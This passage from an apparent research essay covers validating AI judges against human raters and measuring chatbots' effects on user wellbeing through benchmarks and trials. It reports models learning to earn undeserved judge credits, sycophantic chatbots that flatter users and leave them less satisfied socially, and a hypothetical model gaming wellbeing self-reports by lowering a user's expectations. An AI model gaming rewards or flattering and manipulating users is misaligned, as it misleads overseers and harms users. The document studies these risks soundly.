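3. Calculate how well the judge agrees with individual raters and how well the raters agree with one another, using the same responses and the same measure.
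4. Repeat the calculation for each category of task, and count undeserved credits separately from missed ones.
5. Test whether length or order affects the verdicts.

Asking the judge the same question several times is easy, and the answers usually match, but this isn't enough to show that the judge is reliable. Tiwari (2026) shows why in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, and two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each response three times using a rubric.

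| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. Subtracting 23 points from its scores would correct most of its overscoring, but their correlation with people's scores would stay at 0.275 because Llama would still rank the responses differently from people. The two models' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with people's, so agreement between model judges can't replace a human check.

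The results also varied by category. Llama's correlation with people was 0.592 for factual questions and 0.026 for mathematics, while Qwen's were 0.678 and 0.506. For writing, the category closest to a goal without a formula, the correlations were only 0.156 for Llama and 0.132 for Qwen. These figures are rough because each category had only 60 responses. If the measured correlation is 0.13, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.37.

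These results are little evidence about the best current judges. Both judges were small, and the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. Half of the responses were no more than 77 characters long. The human scores were also unusually similar, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two people, compared with 0.654 in the study of image captions described earlier. People apparently found these responses easy to score, which makes the judges look worse by comparison. On a task where people disagree more, a correlation of 0.34 might be closer to what one person achieves.

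The human sample must be fresh because training changes the responses being judged. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on responses from the untrained model, it agreed with the stronger judges on 82.9 percent of medical criteria, but by the end of training most of the new credits it gave were wrong. Undeserved credits are more dangerous than missed ones because the model can learn to earn more of them. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credits on 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and 19.8 percent of the science ones.

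Tiwari tested for length effects by checking whether the correlation with people changed after accounting for length. It barely changed, going from 0.275 to 0.265 for Llama and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen. A more direct test is to pad 100 responses with sentences that repeat what they already contain. If the judge's scores go up, the judge is rewarding length.

To test a judge that compares pairs for order effects, the evaluator shows it each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. If the judge picks whichever response comes first in 40 out of 200 pairs, a fifth of its verdicts depend on order. Raychev and colleagues judged every pair both ways during training and discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out.

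A rubric can describe what people want even if the model judge applying it makes mistakes, so the rubric and the judge need separate checks. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots notice needs that users have only hinted at. A model judge scored the responses against rubrics fixed before the chatbot answered. In a separate study, people compared a chatbot's usual responses with ones it wrote when it could see the rubric, and preferred the latter in 80 percent of 144 comparisons, leaving out ties. People therefore seem to like what the rubric describes. But they didn't check the judge's marks, so the study doesn't show how often the judge applied the rubric correctly. Clinicians did check the judges' marks for VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, and found that consistent model judges still missed many harmful conversations.

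### When to return to a human panel

Even a validated judge needs checking again as the system learns to please it. This schedule assumes a training run with four planned pauses.

| When | Who judges | What should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Human panel and model judge, on the same responses | The judge agrees with people much less than they agree with one another |
| Every 20 steps or so | A stronger model from another company, on prompts not used in training | Its scores fall while the training reward rises |
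| At each pause, and whenever the stronger model's scores fall | Human panel, comparing the current version with the best earlier one | People prefer the earlier version |
| Before release | New human panel, plus experts who talk freely with the system | People prefer the version already in use, or the experts raise a concern that nobody can explain away |
| After release | Human panel, on a sample of real conversations that users have agreed to share | Problems appear that the earlier checks missed |

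Comparing each version with the best earlier one matters because a system can get worse for a long time and still beat its starting point. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, for example, training could have continued long after the peak before anyone noticed the decline.

The human checks during training are affordable. By the earlier calculation, detecting a win rate of 55 percent takes about 1,052 comparisons, so the checks at all four pauses take about 4,200. This is 5 percent of the number of pairs that the judges compared in a typical story-writing run. At about $5 per comparison, roughly what the Minecraft organisers paid, the checks would cost about $21,000. The developer should spread the comparisons over 100 or more people.

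The developer should also decide before training which results will block a release, so that nobody has to weigh an expert's unease against good scores when a launch is due. The panel's judgements must stay out of training. If the developer does use them to improve the reward model or rewrite the rubric, the next check needs new raters and new prompts.

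## Checking judgements against people's wellbeing

All the checks described so far end with someone judging a response. When the goal is to improve a person's wellbeing, the good or harm happens later, in that person's life. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy. A rater who reads one such answer has no reason to mark it down, but after several weeks of them the user may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation.

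Even a rater who could follow the user's life would find it hard to judge the advice. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may be happier a year later because the advice was good, or because an old colleague offered them work. The rater can't see how the year would have gone after a different reply. Two raters who agree about everything that happened may still disagree about whether the user is better off.

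### Three accounts of wellbeing

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering matter. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well when they get what they want, whether or not they enjoy it. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

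These accounts often agree, since most people want friends and enjoy having them. To see how they can conflict, call the user who wants to quit her job Dana, and suppose that a chatbot's advice could lead her to any of three lives:

- Dana stays in her job and learns to laugh off her manager. Her days are pleasant, but she never opens the bakery she has wanted for ten years.
- Dana opens the bakery. She is tired and worried most of the time, but she has what she wanted and would not give it up.
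- Dana joins her family's firm in her home town. She finds the place dull and still wishes she had the bakery, but she grows close to her father again, learns a skilled trade and recovers her health.

A hedonist would choose the first life, a desire theorist the second, and an objective-list theorist probably the third. So raters who hold different accounts of wellbeing could disagree about which advice was best for Dana, even if they could see all three futures.

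### What the questionnaires measure

A hedonist would ask people about their feelings. The Subcomponents of Affect Scale, for example, covers pleasant states (calm, wellbeing and vigour) and unpleasant ones (depression, anxiety and anger). Such scores can change quickly, which helps in a short study. But on most days they would make Dana's bakery look like a mistake.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, is closer to the desire account. People rate five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings are added to give a total from 5 to 35. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 6, 5 and 3 give 23, just above the neutral point of 20. The scale's main attraction is that people apply their own standards. But someone who expects little can score highly, as can someone who wrongly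 believes that their partner is faithful. The statements cover life as a whole, so one good piece of advice may not visibly change the total.

The PERMA Profiler, which Butler and Kern published in 2016, is closer to a list of goods. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. People answer 23 questions on scales from 0 to 10, including how far they lead a purposeful and meaningful life. The score for each of the five elements is the average of three answers. Reporting the elements separately shows whether someone has gained accomplishment at the expense of relationships, which a single average would hide. But the researchers chose the elements, and someone who cares most about religious duty may not find it among them.

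These questionnaires differ less than the theories do, because they all rely on what people say about themselves. On an objective-list theory, friendship is good for Dana whether or not she notices it, but the Profiler records only her own view of her relationships. Her answers may also depend on her mood that day or on what she thinks the researchers want to hear.

### Scoring text for flourishing

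Benchmarks are the easiest way to study wellbeing because they don't require following users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, health and finances. More than three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer. A model's health score depends partly on answering anatomy questions correctly, and its faith score partly on answering factual questions about world religions. The remaining questions are open ones about people's lives, and language models grade the answers.

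The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores in the seven areas, so a very low score in one area drags down the total. OpenAI's o3 came first of 28 models with 72 out of 100, and its lowest score was 43, for faith and spirituality. Hilliard and colleagues added that area to the Harvard framework they built on, which treats religious community as one route to flourishing. They cited research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Without faith and spirituality, o3 would have scored 78, so the choice of areas affects the result.

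The health scores raise doubts about the judges. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23 percent of the factual health questions right, compared with 78 percent for o3. But the judges gave its open answers about health 88 out of 100, close to o3's 92. Both models may have given sensible everyday advice, or the judges may have rewarded a supportive tone and missed errors.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models in whole conversations. It combines 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A language model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns and tries to provoke a failure, then another model checks whether a particular good or bad behaviour occurred. In 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of tests and avoided the harmful one in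 53.1 percent. The judging model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed (kappa 0.667).

These percentages don't show how often chatbots harm people, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. The criteria are also based on the assumption that particular behaviours are good for users. For example, when a learner asks a chatbot to choose between a design and a programming course, the chatbot passes if it invites the learner to weigh their own interests and priorities. This may help some learners become more independent, but one who has already thought about the choice for a month might be better off with a straight answer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers ultimately need to relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes.

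### Asking raters to predict the benefit

Raters can at least try to predict what will happen to a person. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. For each request, they collected two popular human replies and generated two more with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked 161 people in jobs such as teaching, coaching and human resources to rank the replies without knowing their source. The raters first chose the best reply overall, then imagined the person following each one for several months and ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit.

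Raters ranked both models' replies above the human replies, and the models' lead grew when raters considered the long term. But the researchers did not follow up with the people who had asked for advice, so the long-term ranking is still the raters' immediate judgement of what would help. The raters may have been imagining how well a clear, orderly plan would work for someone who sticks to it, even though the person had asked for help because they struggle to stick to plans.

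The question's wording also changed the winner in a smaller study with 49 raters and edited replies. A human reply revised by a language model came first for overall quality, while a revised GPT-4o reply came first for long-term benefit. An evaluator who cares about long-term benefit should therefore ask about it directly, but still needs to check whether the raters' predictions come true.

### Trials that follow people

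Trials can answer that question by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI and measuring how they are doing weeks later. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied companionship in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that agree with their users.

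| Study | People | Length | Main comparison | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | More positive feelings, d = 0.33 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults with regular conversations, 1,506 with only one | 4 weeks | Warmer and colder versions of a model | No discernible benefit to psychosocial health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | Neutral AI | Less satisfaction with social contact, d = 0.20 |

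Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen student with the app would report more positive feelings than a randomly chosen student without it about 59 percent of the time. For a d of 0.20, this would happen about 56 percent of the time.

The Flourish result is encouraging but fragile. Positive feelings did not change significantly within either group, so the result depends on the difference between the two groups' trends. The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general flourishing scale, but the p-values for these trends were all between 0.03 and 0.05. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Students on the waiting list knew they had not received the app, and those who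 had it may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend comparing the app with another activity in future.

Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises the company and holds shares in it. The three authors without such ties handled recruitment and data collection, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. These safeguards are useful, but an independent team should repeat the trial.

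Kirk and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend users. People talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. A month of this produced no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health, but people with the friendlier versions reported about 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, particularly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The comparison group had one conversation instead of none, so the trial is a better test of repeated use than of using AI at all.

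In the sycophancy trial, people discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, while the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides. People with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with others. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They found no significant difference in three of their four main outcomes, including whether people felt understood by other humans. On the fourth, people with the sycophantic AI were closer to treating it as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

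The topics also made harm from flattery more likely, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had taken an unwise action. The trial included a group without AI, but that group completed only the first and last surveys. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) note in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the main estimates compare the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The main result therefore shows that flattery is worse than neutrality for social satisfaction, but not that people would have been better off without a chatbot.

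The same limit applies to a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, which compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice. It used validated measures of loneliness, but as Ruan and colleagues point out, no group went without a chatbot. Surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression cannot make up for the missing comparison group, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots more often.

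### What people liked and how they fared

In the companionship trial, people rated the AI after every conversation. At first, the warmer versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones for being engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from the colder versions. A panel that talked to each version only once would therefore have overestimated how much people would prefer the warmer ones after a month.

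The warmer versions were never rated significantly more helpful, even at the start, so an evaluator might avoid some of the error by asking whether a conversation was helpful instead of whether it was engaging. But asking about helpfulness did not work in the sycophancy trial, where people consistently rated the flattering AI as more helpful than the neutral one. They also felt better after talking to it, yet three weeks of this left them no happier than people with the neutral AI and less satisfied with their social lives.

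Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 other people a short conversation with each of three versions and asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering version got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on this vote would have released the version that did worse on social satisfaction in the longer trial.

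Following advice is not a reliable sign of benefiting from it either. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, people in earlier research by Luettgau and colleagues reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That 2025 paper is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

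Liking and benefit may have gone together in the Flourish trial, since 58 percent of the app's users described better wellbeing when asked what it was like to use. But users gave these answers at the end of the trial, so the answers are not an independent early rating. The app lets users rate conversations, and researchers could compare those ratings with later wellbeing, but this trial did not collect usage data from the app, to protect users' privacy.

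These results show that a more popular version of an AI can fail to leave people better off, and may leave them slightly worse off on some measures. The results compare groups, so they do not show that the people who most enjoyed their conversations fared worst.

### Should developers train models for wellbeing?

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users would choose the mode and the chatbot's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would give a short reason for any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Surveys days or weeks later would measure results such as regret and progress towards the user's goals.

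They describe three training signals, in order of cost. The cheapest would reward behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a user consider another person's perspective. A more expensive method would train a model to predict from the early stages of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive would follow users over time and favour the kinds of conversation they regretted less. Only the last uses people's later reports directly, though researchers could check the cheaper signals against those reports.

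One objection is that such a chatbot would be paternalistic. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", where users ask a system to help them live up to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals. The proposal is closer to the first because users choose the mode. But a user who turns on a "wellbeing mode" may not realise which account of wellbeing it follows. If the developer rewards calm and good moods, the chatbot might steer Dana away from her bakery for reasons she would reject. Asking her at the start what she hopes to achieve, and measuring progress towards that, would give her more control.

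Making the mode optional creates another problem, because people who prefer flattery can leave it off. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering different styles will be enough, based on the choices 500 people made in their study, and want developers to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves. But their participants chose between unlabelled versions after three turns with each, and might have chosen differently if they had been told the long-term aims of each version. The two proposals are also compatible, since a developer can stop its default model from endorsing bad decisions without turning it into a coach.

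Small effects are a more serious problem for training than for evaluation. Detecting a d of 0.20 with 80 percent power takes about 392 people per group, which a company can easily afford. Detecting a d of 0.05, a plausible effect for a minor update, takes about 6,300 per group. Training is harder because one person's follow-up provides very little information about the reply they received. With a d of 0.20, someone who used the better version fares better than someone who used the worse version only 56 percent of the time. Training on such pairs would be like using raters who are right 56 percent of the time and take six weeks to answer. Even effects this small could matter across hundreds of millions of users, so they deserve attention despite being hard to measure.

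People who drop out can also create a false result or hide a real one. Suppose that 80 percent of the people in each of two groups rate their lives 6 out of 7 and the rest rate them 3, so both groups average 5.4. If a tenth of the first group leaves at random, its average stays at 5.4. If a tenth of the second group leaves and all of them had rated their lives 3, its average rises to 5.67. The second group then appears to be ahead by 0.27 points, even though the dropout rates are identical. That gap is larger than the difference in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial. In that trial, 15.7 percent of people in the AI groups did not finish, and by the last week of the Flourish trial more than a quarter of the students did not answer.

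The most worrying objection is that a model trained on self-reports could learn to improve the reports without improving people's lives. It might lower Dana's expectations, keep telling her how far she has come, or talk her out of regretting a bad decision. Her answers would improve in each case, and on some accounts of wellbeing part of the improvement would be real. This is the same over-optimisation seen in reward models, but it is harder to detect because the user is sincere. Ruan and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with behavioural and administrative records. For job advice, these might show whether the user has found work or run up debts. As with the panel's judgements, some of these measures must stay out of training.

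Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Given the objections, developers should keep to that order. The case for measuring what happens to users is strong, but nobody has shown that the available measures are good enough to optimise.

### Testing whether the panel predicts the outcome

Following every user of every new model for weeks would be slow and intrusive. A more practical approach is to run one large study that tests the predictive validity of panel ratings, then use the panel for routine checks if its ratings predict how people fare. For job advice, the study could work as follows:

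1. Recruit people who are deciding whether to leave a job. Record their life satisfaction, mood, savings and what they hope to achieve.
2. Assign each person at random to one of 20 versions of the assistant, which differ in how readily they agree, challenge or ask questions. Give another group no assistant.
3. Ask users to rate the conversation immediately. With their permission, have a separate panel rate how helpful it was and predict how satisfied the user will be with the decision in six weeks.
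4. Six weeks later, have researchers who don't work for the developer ask about regret and progress towards the user's stated goal, repeat the first questionnaires and find out whether the person has a job. Pay everyone equally for answering, and make a special effort to reach people who don't reply.
5. For each version, calculate the average rating and the average outcome, adjusting the outcome for how people were doing at the start. Then calculate the correlation between the two across the 20 versions.

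Progress towards the user's own goal is a good main outcome to set in advance, because a single conversation is more likely to change that than to change general life satisfaction. Researchers should report the other measures too, since a version that helps people reach their goals but makes them miserable would otherwise look like a success.

Comparing versions is safer than comparing individuals, because cheerful people may give high ratings and also do well whatever advice they receive. Random assignment spreads cheerful people evenly across the versions, apart from chance differences.

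The number of versions matters as much as the number of people. If a study of five versions found a correlation of 0.6 between ratings and outcomes, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.60 to 0.97, which is too wide to be of much use. With 20 versions, it would run from 0.21 to 0.82. Each version also needs enough users. With 200 per version, about 80 percent of the variance in the adjusted averages would reflect real differences between versions, if the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 (measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes) and people's starting scores correlate at 0.7 with their later ones. Twenty versions would therefore need 4,000 people, or about 5,300 if a quarter drop out, plus the group without an assistant. The two companionship trials had 3,534 people between them, so a study of this size is realistic.

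The researchers can then compare the users' immediate ratings, the panel's helpfulness ratings and the panel's predictions with the outcomes. If the panel's predictions correlate with the outcomes and the users' ratings don't, the developer should stop treating a thumbs-up as a sign of benefit. If none correlates, the panel may be guessing badly, the questionnaires may be missing the effects, or the advice may make little difference. A second follow-up after six months and the group without an assistant would help to distinguish between these explanations.

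If the panel's ratings did predict how people's lives go, that would justify using the panel only for similar users, decisions and versions. A developer who then trained a model against the panel would need to follow a new group of people to find out whether the ratings were still predictive.
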